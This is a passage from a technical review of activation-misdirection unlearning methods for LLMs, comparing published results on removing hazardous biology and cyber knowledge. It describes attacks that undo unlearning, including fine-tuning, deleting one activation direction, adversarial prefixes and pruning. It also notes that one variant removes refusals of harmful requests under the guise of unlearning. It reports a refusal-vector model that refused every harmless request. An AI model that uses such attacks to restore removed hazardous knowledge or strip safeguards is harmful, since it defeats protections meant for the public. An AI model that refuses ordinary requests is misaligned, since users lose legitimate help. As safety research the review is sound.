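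The other experiments support this reading. Each one pairs a concept vector with a random one, and the paper lists the $c$ for the concept vector. If the random runs used the same value, their WMDP score falls as $c$ grows, from 52.1% at $c$ = 40 to 47.9% at 68 and 37.7% at 120, and the runs at 50, 60 and 90 follow the same trend. A random direction can therefore also cause forgetting under RAb if the shift is long enough, although at $c$ = 120 MMLU had dropped by 4.6 points.

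### Directions that stand for a concept

Researchers have found that some concepts correspond roughly to one direction in a model's activations. To find the direction for truthfulness, Dang and colleagues paired questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with true and false answers. They trained a probe to distinguish the true answers from the false ones by their activations at layer 7, and used the probe's normalized weights as the target direction.

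The table compares this truth vector with a random one. The last column gives the TruthfulQA score for questions with a single correct option.

| Model | Method | WMDP average | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
| | RAd, random | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| | RAd, truth | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 |
| | RMU, truth | 24.9 | 53.8 | 39.5 |
| | RAb, truth | 32.9 | 52.0 | 26.1 |
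| Mistral-7B | Original | 55.7 | 59.6 | 28.2 |
| | RAd, random | 25.5 | 53.6 | 28.6 |
| | RAd, truth | 25.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |
| | RMU, truth | 25.5 | 53.6 | 31.2 |
| | RAb, truth | 29.7 | 50.2 | 24.1 |

The truth vector did not improve unlearning. On Zephyr-7B, WMDP was 2.6 points higher and MMLU one point lower than with the random vector. But the truth vector raised the TruthfulQA score by 5.9 points on both models with RAd. A second multiple-choice score, for questions with several correct answers, rose by 7.3 points on both. On open-ended questions, the average gain was 5.3 points for Zephyr-7B and 12.7 for Mistral-7B, compared with 2.0 and 0.8 for a random vector.

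The size of these gains is uncertain. Dang and colleagues describe a held-out half of TruthfulQA only for the open-ended questions, so the multiple-choice scores may include questions used to train the probe. The open-ended results are also unstable. The change in one open-ended score (BLEU) was +8.9 when the probe used 3% of the data, −5.3 with 60%, and +7.9 with 90%. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because RAb with the same vector lowered the multiple-choice scores.

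The gains on TruthfulQA are odd, since the retain term should keep activations unchanged outside the subjects of the forget set. They mean that the intervention also affects activations on unrelated prompts. A random vector may affect these prompts just as much, but the effect of a concept vector has a recognisable form.

In some results, random vectors do damage performance on ordinary tasks. One test measures how often the model replies with a country's capital when prompted with only the country's name and the word "Label". Zephyr-7B did so 24.6% of the time before unlearning and 11.2% after RAd with a random vector. A vector trained to represent the instruction "name the capital" raised the figure to 69.0%. The vector for naming a person's language cut accuracy on capitals to 0.7%, which contradicts Dang and colleagues' claim that such vectors leave unrelated tasks unaffected.

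The damage was worse on film reviews. Before unlearning, Mistral-7B always labelled positive reviews either positive or negative. In one run with a random vector, it gave neither answer for 93.2% of them. MMLU in that run was 51.3%, which would alert a careful developer, but the developer couldn't tell from that score that the model had almost completely failed at such a simple task.

The vector alone does not produce selective forgetting. When Dang and colleagues added the truth vector to the original model's activations at run time, without training, TruthfulQA scores improved, but WMDP and MMLU scores either both stayed the same or both fell. The model has to learn from the forget and retain sets when to apply the shift.

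### Refusals instead of nonsense

A random target tends to make a model write gibberish on the removed subject, which is unhelpful to legitimate users and shows attackers that the model has been tampered with. A meaningful target could produce a proper answer, such as a refusal. ReVa, a 2026 variant of RMU by Gu and colleagues, replaces the random vector with a refusal vector to make the model more honest about what it will not answer. LUNAR, the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, takes its direction from questions that the model cannot answer, such as questions about invented people or places. It aims to move the activations into a region where the model already responds that it doesn't have the answer.

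Dang and colleagues did not test either method, but their experiment with a refusal vector shows what can go wrong. They trained the probe to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones and used the resulting direction with RAd. Then they counted how often the unlearned models refused harmless instructions:

| Model | Target | Harmless requests refused | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
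| Zephyr-7B | Original | 8.6 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| | RAd, random | 9.6 | 26.0 | 54.9 |
| | RAd, refusal | 37.5 | 26.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.8 | 58.7 | 63.8 |
| | RAd, random | 4.8 | 34.0 | 62.7 |
| | RAd, refusal | 100.0 | 31.8 | 62.5 |

Llama-3-8B with the refusal vector refused every harmless request in the test, which makes it useless as an assistant. It still looks like a success by the usual measures, because WMDP fell by 26.9 points and MMLU by only 1.3. MMLU doesn't detect the refusals because it doesn't require the model to write a reply.

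The jump in refusals from 3.8% to 100% is too large to be explained by errors in the count, which matches phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I do not" and so will include some replies that were not refusals. The choice of probe is a more likely cause. The probe finds a direction for "this request is harmful" rather than "I don't know this", so any spillover makes the later layers process ordinary requests as harmful. LUNAR's unanswerable questions might avoid that error, but spillover would still make the model respond as if it lacked knowledge that it has. RAb with the refusal vector had the opposite effect on Llama-3-8B, reducing refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. Someone could remove a model's safeguards this way and present the change as unlearning.

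A model can also give coherent answers without refusing. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) propose Rank-One Concept Redirection in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. The method edits the weights in seconds, without training, so that the model treats one concept as another. In their example, a model asked about Stephen King answers with information about Donald Trump. They report that the answers read as naturally as the model's normal output, but the answers are wrong and a user has no way to notice. The approach also suits named people better than a field like virology, where it's unclear which single concept to redirect.

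A model may also learn to refuse only one kind of question. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions about 200 well-known people with refusals. The probability of the correct answer fell by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. Their method trains on the model's replies, whereas RAd and RMU train on activations from running text, so the failure may not carry over. Still, a refusal target needs to be tested with several question formats to show that it does more than change how the model responds.

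### Weighting the entries one by one

Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (SRMU), the method in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, tries to push hardest on the entries of the activation that matter most for the forget set. It works as follows:

1. Average the activations at the target layer over batches of forget-set text and of retain-set text. Call the results $v_f$ and $v_r$.
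2. Compute an importance score for each entry. The version that worked best is $I = \log\big(1 + v_f/(v_r + \epsilon)\big)$, which is large where the forget-set average exceeds the retain-set average. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.
3. Divide all scores by the largest one, so that none exceeds 1.
4. Draw a vector $V$ whose entries are +1 or −1, each by a coin flip.
5. Train with the usual two-term loss, using the target $c\,V\odot I$.

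The formula in step 2 must be incomplete, because activations have negative entries and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. The program presumably uses absolute values. A second version of the score multiplies $v_f$ by $v_r$ to find entries that both sets use. These entries require caution, according to the paper, but a high score makes the target larger at them, so this version pushes them hardest.

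Calling the method selective is also a problem, because an entry with a score of zero gets a target of zero rather than its original value. The loss therefore pushes the entries that matter least toward zero. Leaving them unchanged would require the target $h^{\text{orig}} + c\,V\odot I$, as in RAd. In practice this may do little harm. In an experiment, setting the whole target to zero barely changed the model, with WMDP at 53.9% and MMLU at 58.4%. This fits the earlier observation that training adds a vector to an activation much more easily than it shrinks the activation.

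With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU offers little. On Zephyr-7B it scored 27.2% on WMDP and 57.1% on MMLU, compared with 28.4% and 56.9% for RMU. The more interesting result comes from retain texts in the same fields as the forget set, where RMU and Adaptive RMU had struggled:

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
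| Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

SRMU's biology score was about 10 points lower than RMU's, and its MMLU score was slightly higher. This is a better trade-off, but after unlearning the model still kept a third of its margin above chance in biology and about 60% in cyber, and it had lost 6 points on MMLU. In cyber, SRMU was barely better than Adaptive RMU.

The paper concludes that the older methods fail here for structural reasons, not because of poor settings. But its search varied only the length of the target and kept $\alpha$ at 1,200. Like the earlier experiment with these retain texts, it does not show whether a smaller $\alpha$ would have helped.

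*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* also describes $V$ as giving semantic control over the direction. Coin flips have no semantics, and two such vectors are as close to perpendicular as two draws from the sphere. The experiments that swap out parts of the method, all with Wikitext as the retain set, suggest that $V$ contributes very little:

| Version | WMDP average | MMLU |
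|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.2 | 57.1 |
| $V$ with entries between 0 and 1 | 27.6 | 56.7 |
| No importance scores | 25.0 | 51.7 |
| All entries of $V$ equal to +1 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| All entries of $V$ equal to −1 | 25.6 | 24.8 |

Replacing the coin flips with entries between 0 and 1, much as in RMU, changed both scores by 0.4 points. Dropping the importance scores did more harm, but it also lengthened the target, since every entry then has full weight. A longer target usually causes stronger forgetting and more damage. Without a new search over $c$, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the weighting from that of the length.

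In the last two rows, setting all entries to the same sign wrecked the model. This seems more likely to have happened because the target was too long for that direction than because the diagonal is special, so the result may not show that direction matters a great deal. The vectors in the second row have a cosine of 0.87 with the all-positive one and did no such harm. If the program used them without normalizing, they were also only 58% as long. A search over $c$ would settle the question here too.

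### Where direction matters and length does not suffice

The target's direction has made almost no difference to forgetting at layer 7 once its length is tuned. RMU's nearly diagonal vectors, RSV's Gaussian vectors, SRMU's coin-flip vectors and the truth vector all bring Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score to between 25% and 29%.

The target's direction may matter more in deeper layers. Dang and colleagues repeated RAd at layers 15 and 30 of Zephyr-7B. The length still had to grow with depth, from $c$ = 14 at layer 7 to 35 at layer 15 and 2,600 at layer 30. At layer 15, the random and truth vectors gave nearly the same WMDP average, 29.9% and 30.1%. At layer 30, the random vector left it at 47.9%, while the truth vector lowered it to 32.0% and kept MMLU at 57.2%. This may be because only two layers remain after layer 30, so the effect depends more on whether their weights respond to the direction.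 These results come from one run per vector, though, and the truth vector no longer improved the single-answer TruthfulQA score at layer 30.

The target's direction might also affect how quickly fine-tuning restores knowledge. After RAd with a random vector, fine-tuning on just five texts from the biology forget set raised Zephyr-7B's biology score from 26.8% to 59.0%. The score reached 44.8% with a refusal vector and 29.1% with a vector for positive sentiment. With the truth vector it was 25.3%, but MMLU fell to 47.4% in that run, so the fine-tuning may just have damaged the model. Fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts produced a similar gap between the random vector and the others. However, the vectors also differed in length, at 23 for sentiment, 18 for refusal and 14 for truth. Dang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on somewhat more text fully restored the knowledge.

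A different attack removes any advantage by computing the average difference between the activations of the unlearned and original models, then deleting that direction from the unlearned model. Biology accuracy returned to between 62.5% and 63.8% for all four vectors, compared with 63.9% in the original model. An attacker who has the original model would not need this attack, but the test shows that the knowledge was still in the weights. Because RAd adds one fixed vector to every forget-set activation, deleting one direction is enough to undo it, whatever that direction represents.

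## Losses added to make misdirection more robust

Changing the target's direction leaves two weaknesses. An RMU model can get an ordinary question wrong just because the question contains a word from the forget set, and fine-tuning can bring the removed knowledge back. Several methods add to the RMU loss to address these weaknesses. Random Noise Augmentation is meant to fix the first, and the others are mainly meant to make relearning harder.

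### Random noise in the retain targets

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares the stray-word problem to a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave wherever it appears. In RMU the trigger is unintentional. The forget term trains the model to move its representations of forget-set words towards the random target, and the model can do the same when one of those words appears in an anatomy question.

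Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) changes only the retain term of the loss:

1. Run a retain-set passage through the frozen copy of the original model.
2. At layer 7, draw a vector $\delta$ whose entries are Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\nu$, and add it to the copy's activations.
3. Train the model to match these noisy activations instead of the clean ones.

The new retain term is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h - (h^{\text{orig}} + \delta)\rVert^2, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I)$$

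The noise is meant to blur the boundary around forget-set words, so that a single one no longer sets off the disturbance. The argument for this rests on a formula for the probability that an RNA model cancels the effect of a stray word.

Suppose that the word shifts an activation by random noise $\epsilon$ with variance $\eta$. The loss on the correct answer then changes by about $g\cdot\epsilon$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The derivation treats RNA as adding independent noise to the activations, $\delta_1$ when the word is present and $\delta_2$ when it is absent. If $g'$ is the gradient with the word present, the change in the loss becomes

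$$g\cdot\epsilon + g'\cdot\delta_1 - g\cdot\delta_2$$

RNA counts as successful if the added noise brings this change to zero or reverses its sign. The ratio of two independent Gaussian variables follows a Cauchy distribution, which gives

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1 + \lVert g'\rVert/\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

More noise raises this probability, but never above one half. If $\nu$ equals $\eta$ and the two gradients have the same length, the probability is 0.30. The derivation gives 0.35 because it adds standard deviations where it should add variances.

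A larger problem is that the added noise is symmetric, so it is as likely to at least double the harm as to cancel it. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect an improvement on average. The formula also describes a model with noise in its activations at run time, whereas RNA adds noise only to the training targets.

The loss itself shows how little the noise changes. If $d$ is the number of entries in an activation, averaging over the noise gives

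$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\lVert h - h^{\text{orig}} - \delta\rVert^2 = \lVert h - h^{\text{orig}}\rVert^2 + \nu d$$

The last term is a constant, so the average gradient is the same as in ordinary RMU. The same cancellation made RAd fail when it drew a new vector at every step, because it removed the push towards forgetting. In RNA, the cancellation leaves the protection of the retain set intact. Any benefit of RNA must therefore come from the randomness of the individual training steps. Noisy steps tend to lead training towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the model affect the loss less.

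The noise is also larger than the theory assumes. The best value for RMU was $\nu$ = 0.03. If this is a variance, as in the formula, the noise vector in Zephyr-7B has a length of about 11, compared with 6.5 for RMU's target. If the code uses it as a standard deviation, the length is about 1.9.

### What RNA improved

The results on perturbed MMLU, which replaces a wrong answer with a forget-set term, are better than the theory. The comparison also includes two routine training options, weight decay and dropout. All scores are percentages for Zephyr-7B.

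| Method | Addition | WMDP average | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | none | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| | weight decay | 28.9 | 57.1 | 49.7 |
| | dropout | 29.5 | 57.1 | 49.4 |
| | RNA | 29.8 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | none | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| | weight decay | 29.1 | 56.6 | 39.2 |
| | dropout | 29.4 | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| | RNA | 30.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
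| RSV | none | 28.4 | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| | weight decay | 27.6 | 56.3 | 49.5 |
| | dropout | 29.5 | 57.0 | 50.9 |
| | RNA | 29.6 | 57.1 | 56.4 |

RNA recovered 40% of the accuracy that RMU had lost on these questions and about 80% of what Adaptive RMU had lost. The 13.3-point gain for Adaptive RMU is unlikely to be due to chance. A percentage drop reported elsewhere in the paper implies a baseline of 41.7% instead of 43.3%, which suggests that measurements of the same method vary by only a point or two.

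Weight decay and dropout helped RMU about half as much as RNA did, and both made Adaptive RMU worse. But the comparison favours RNA, because its reported result is the best from ten noise scales, while weight decay and dropout were each tested at a single setting.

Every RNA model also scored 1.2 to 1.6 points higher on WMDP. RNA may improve perturbed MMLU simply by weakening unlearning, since the group also found that a smaller $c$ or $\beta$ improves that score. Adam could cause this weakening, because it divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients, and noise makes the gradients larger. Weaker unlearning is probably not the whole explanation, though, because dropout raised Adaptive RMU's WMDP score by 0.8 points, more than half of RNA's 1.4, yet lowered its perturbed MMLU score. Lowering $\beta$ until the WMDP score reached 30.0% would give a cleaner comparison.

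For plain RMU, the gain also depends on the stray term. The main test used the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. In a second test, the group inserted longer phrases from the forget set, choosing those closest in meaning to the documents they came from. RNA no longer helped RMU at all:

| Length of inserted phrase | RMU | RMU + RNA | RSV | RSV + RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
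| 4 | 48.3 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 54.2 |
| 8 | 44.6 | 42.8 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 16 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 43.7 | 44.2 |

RSV still benefited when the phrases were short, but the gain almost disappeared at length 16. Adaptive RMU improved from 49.3% to 54.7% at length 2 and from 44.4% to 50.0% at length 4. For lengths 8 and 16, the paper repeats the scores of 54.7% and 50.0% and lists gains that do not match the baselines beside them. These entries look like copying errors, so it's unclear whether RNA helps Adaptive RMU with longer phrases.

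The misdirection methods had little effect on other abilities, changing scores by no more than 1.4 points on eight tests of common sense, science, truthfulness and similar skills.

### RNA and recovery of the removed knowledge

Unlearned models trained with RNA regained the removed knowledge faster than those trained without it when fine-tuned on between 5 and 1,000 passages from a WMDP forget set. The RNA models also regained more of it after fine-tuning on Wikitext, although their WMDP scores stayed well below the original model's.

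The group suggests that the flatter loss also makes fine-tuning easier. If so, the flatness that keeps a stray word from disrupting the answer to an ordinary question also helps an attacker fine-tune the model. A developer who only serves the model through an interface may accept this, but it is a bad tradeoff for a model with public weights.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* also tests attacks that don't retrain the model. One deletes a single direction from the activations, as in the attack that undid RAd. Another searches for a prefix, added to the question, that gets the answer out of the model. A third sets to zero those neurons that matter for unlearning but not for general ability. Here is the accuracy on WMDP biology, where the original model scored 64.5%:

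| Method | No attack | Deleted direction | Adversarial prefix | Pruned neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 64.0 | 30.9 | 57.7 |
| RMU + RNA | 30.5 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4 | 64.8 | 43.9 | 57.0 |
| Adaptive RMU + RNA | 31.3 | 58.8 | 34.6 | 56.1 |

With RNA, deleting the direction recovers slightly less knowledge but still restores more than 80% of the lost accuracy. RNA has opposite effects on the two methods' resistance to adversarial prefixes. Pruning works almost equally well with and without RNA.

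### Removing the principal components before computing the loss

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) targets relearning directly. It starts from the question of which directions unlearning moves the activations in, and which of those movements fine-tuning undoes.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) find the directions using principal component analysis. They collect a model's activations on the forget set and subtract the average. The first principal component is the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant components account for most of the variation, and the rest, called minor components, form a long tail.

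They then measured the movement along each component during unlearning and the fraction of it that relearning reversed. Most of the movement was along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but a much smaller fraction of the movement along minor components. They found the same pattern with several unlearning methods, including RMU.

One explanation is that dominant components carry information that many passages share, such as topic or grammar. An attacker who fine-tunes on some of these passages gets similar gradients from all of them, so the repair carries over to passages the attacker doesn't have. Minor components are more likely to carry details of a single passage, so gradients from different passages point in different directions and largely cancel out.

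Xiao and colleagues also derive a formula for the share of the change along component $k$ that relearning reverses:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-a\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the original activations along that component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $a$ is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% of the change along the second. An attacker who trains 100 times as long reverses 99% of the second change too, so the formula describes a delay. Only the argument about cancelling gradients gives a reason to expect lasting protection.

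The derivation fits RMU poorly because it assumes that training changes the model only slightly and that the target adds little to the overall pattern of changes. RMU's target is often longer than the activation it replaces, and it pushes every token in the same direction. The measurements on RMU therefore support the idea better than the proof does.

MCU removes the dominant part of the activation before the forget term compares it with the target:

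$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\sum_t \lVert P(h_t) - c\,u\rVert^2$$

The vector $v_0$ points along the average activation, and $v_1$ to $v_{K-1}$ are the top principal components. Since $v_0$ need not be perpendicular to the others, an exact projection would first have to orthogonalize it against them. The part of the target $c\,u$ along the removed directions only adds a constant to the loss, because $P(h)$ cannot move towards it. The forget term therefore puts no direct pressure on the dominant components, but they can still change because the same weights produce every part of the activation.

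### MCU's relearning results

Xiao and colleagues tested RMU with MCU on a reduced version of WMDP. The forget set contained short sentences stating the facts behind each question. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on 80% of this material and tested it on the other 20%. They trained for up to 100 passes through the data and reported the highest smoothed accuracy reached during training. This attack is much longer than those in other papers, which often fine-tune on only a few dozen samples.

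They also combined MCU with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), by Sondej and Yang. CIR removes dominant directions from the gradient before each weight update, whereas MCU removes them from the activation in the loss.

| Method | Cyber: MMLU | Cyber: before relearning | Cyber: after relearning | Biology: MMLU | Biology: before relearning | Biology: after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
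| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 |

MCU alone barely helped RMU. It lowered accuracy after relearning by 0.7 points in cyber and 1.1 in biology, and in cyber it also lowered the MMLU score by 3.5 points. The held-out fifth of the test set contained only about 41 of the 203 cyber questions and 29 of the 144 biology questions, so a one-point difference in accuracy is negligible.

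MCU had a larger effect on a third forget set, which covers the dates of twentieth-century events. Accuracy after relearning fell from 64.3% to 54.9%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 56.8% to 52.0%.

The combination with CIR looks better, with accuracy after relearning 7.2 points lower in cyber and 8.1 points lower in biology than with CIR alone. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between accuracy before and after relearning, which in cyber shrank from 22.5 to 11.6 points, but accuracy after relearning is the better measure of what an attacker obtains. About a third of the reduction in the gap comes from weaker initial unlearning, as the combined model scored 31.7% before relearning, compared with 28.0% for CIR alone.

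The plain RMU baseline is also unusually weak. It lost 12.3 and 19.6 points on MMLU, far more than the one or two points it typically lost with Wikitext as the retain text. Xiao and colleagues used retain texts from the same fields as the forget sets, and RMU had already performed poorly in that setting. CIR prevented most of this damage, a larger and clearer benefit than any from MCU alone.

The best evidence that dominant components matter comes from experiments with another method, MLP Breaking, which trains a layer's MLP to produce outputs perpendicular to the original ones. Using CIR as well, Xiao and colleagues found that cyber accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the top components, 36.9% when they removed the same number of middle components, and 37.6% when they removed random directions, so the effect depends on which directions are removed. When they compared models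 with nearly the same initial accuracy, MCU lowered cyber accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6%. They did not run either check with RMU.

### Training against the worst change to the weights

Relearning changes a model's weights, so a natural defence is to train a model whose forgetting survives such changes. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this for small changes. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, combine it with RMU and other unlearning methods. With $\theta$ for the weights, the loss becomes

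$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\epsilon) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The inner maximum stands for the change $\epsilon$, of length at most $\rho$, that undoes the most forgetting. Finding it exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it in each training step:

1. Compute the gradient of the forget term.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises this term fastest.
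3. Compute the gradient again at the new position.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

SAM flattens the forget term by favouring weights where the term stays low even if the weights change slightly, which should make relearning harder. RNA may also flatten the loss, but around retain-set activations, which apparently makes relearning easier.

Fan and colleagues report that SAM made RMU more resistant to relearning attacks across different numbers of samples and passes through the data, while scores before the attack hardly changed. One of their tests on RMU used a short attack, with 20 samples from the biology forget set and three passes.

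Xiao and colleagues tested the same combination independently, with their much longer attack. These are the accuracies after relearning:

| Forget set | RMU | RMU + SAM | RMU + CIR | RMU + CIR + SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cyber | 54.6 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| WMDP biology | 49.8 | 49.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 |
| Historical dates | 64.3 | 65.6 | 37.4 | 36.6 |

SAM made almost no difference to plain RMU here. The two papers may not contradict each other, because SAM protects the model against weight changes of length $\rho$, and a long attack can move the weights much further. Attack length is only the most obvious explanation, since the papers also used different models, texts and training settings. Tian and Zhou's ALMPU showed a similar pattern, with an advantage over RMU that shrank as the attacker used more samples.

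The large improvement in biology with CIR came with a drop in MMLU from 63.7% to 57.2%. Even so, accuracy after relearning was 6.5 points lower than with CIR and MCU. Xiao and colleagues conclude that MCU is more reliable than SAM, but in their results for RMU with CIR, MCU resists relearning better in cyber and on historical dates, while SAM resists it better in biology.

### Training against the worst change to the activations

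Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model against worst-case changes to its activations instead of its weights. The attacks on RMU and RAd that deleted a single direction show why this might be useful. If the knowledge remains in the model and a simple change to the activations restores it, training can search for such changes and make them fail.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version. It alternates between an adversary and the model:

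1. Hold the weights fixed and search for a small vector $\delta$ that, added to the activations, makes the model produce the unwanted text.
2. Keep $\delta$ in place and update the weights so that the model behaves as intended despite it.

The search takes repeated gradient steps and limits the length of $\delta$. Without this limit, the adversary could replace the activation entirely, which no model could resist.

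A worst-case vector tests the model much harder than random noise of the same length, because the adversary can search for a direction that would restore virology knowledge. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to any such direction.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT improved RMU, gradient ascent and a third unlearning method, and that attackers needed substantially more text to make a model relearn the removed knowledge. An attacker with enough text may still succeed.

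The choice of layers also matters when combining LAT with RMU. In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. As with ALMPU, perturbations at those layers cannot affect an RMU loss at layer 7. The perturbation has to come before the target layer, or the method needs an additional loss on the model's output.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed an invariance penalty meant to preserve unlearning when a later user fine-tunes the model for an unrelated task, without intending an attack. The penalty is small when fine-tuning on a sample task would change the weights little. RMU already withstood Tian and Zhou's fine-tuning on Wikitext, so a harder test is needed to show whether RMU needs the penalty.

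### Layered unlearning

Layered unlearning changes which texts the retain term protects as training goes on. It divides the forget set into parts and removes them in stages, and at each stage the retain term protects the parts not yet removed. The aim is to keep an attacker who has text on one part from recovering the others.

With two parts, A and B, the protection worked in only one direction. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* reports that fine-tuning a layered RMU model on multiple-choice questions from B restored 26% of the lost accuracy on A, while fine-tuning on questions from A restored 95% of the lost accuracy on B. Fine-tuning on running text restored more in both directions, 66% on A and 135% on B. (A rate above 100% means the attacked model did better than the reference for full recovery.) An attacker who has text from A can therefore recover both parts.

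Dividing the forget set into three parts did not remove this weakness. Fine-tuning on questions from the third part restored only 6% of the first, but fine-tuning on questions from the first restored 91% of the second and 133% of the third.

### Computing cost and norm scaling

RMU is cheap partly because it stops at the target layer. Some of the additions preserve this advantage and others don't:

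| Addition | Extra work in each training step | Other work | Results with Adaptive RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA | Draw one random vector | Choose the noise scale | Yes |
| MCU | Subtract $K$ components from each activation | Find the components once, choose $K$ | No |
| SAM | Compute the forget gradient a second time | Choose $\rho$ | No |
| LAT | Search for a perturbation by repeated gradient steps | Choose the layers and the length limit | No |

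RNA needs no extra pass through either model, because RMU already runs retain-set text through the frozen copy. MCU adds a few vector operations and one analysis of the forget-set activations before training. For both methods, tuning takes more compute than the method itself, because each value tested needs a full training run. The experiments covered ten noise scales for RNA and seven values of $K$ for MCU.

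For RMU at layer 7, with layers 5 to 7 trained, SAM's second forget gradient increases the compute per step by about 40%, assuming a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass through the same layers. This increase is manageable when training takes only a few hundred steps.

LAT requires the most computation. In one jailbreak experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues' method used nine times as many passes through the model as ordinary refusal training. If the adversary's goal depends on the predicted text, as it does in targeted LAT, each step of its search must also go through all the layers that RMU normally skips. The total is still modest by the field's standards, since each of Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT runs took less than 12 hours on a single GPU.

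RNA is the only one of these additions with published results for norm scaling. It helped Adaptive RMU more than RMU on perturbed MMLU, but Adaptive RMU also started from a lower score and used a larger noise scale, 0.08 instead of 0.03. The experiment therefore doesn't show that scaling and noise work especially well together. It also applied both methods only at layer 7, where a fixed target already works, so the results are weak evidence about the deeper layers for which norm scaling was designed.

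The other additions would need some adjustment. In MCU, removing the dominant components can shorten the activation. If they hold 90% of its squared length, the remaining vector is only 32% as long. A target with $\beta$ = 5 would be about 16 times the length of the part that training is supposed to move, so a user would have to decide whether to measure the norm before or after the removal. LAT has a similar problem with its limit on perturbation length, because a perturbation that matters next to an activation of norm 3 may do almost nothing next to a target of length 200. Scaling the limit with the target would keep their ratio constant across layers, but nobody has reported whether this makes relearning harder.
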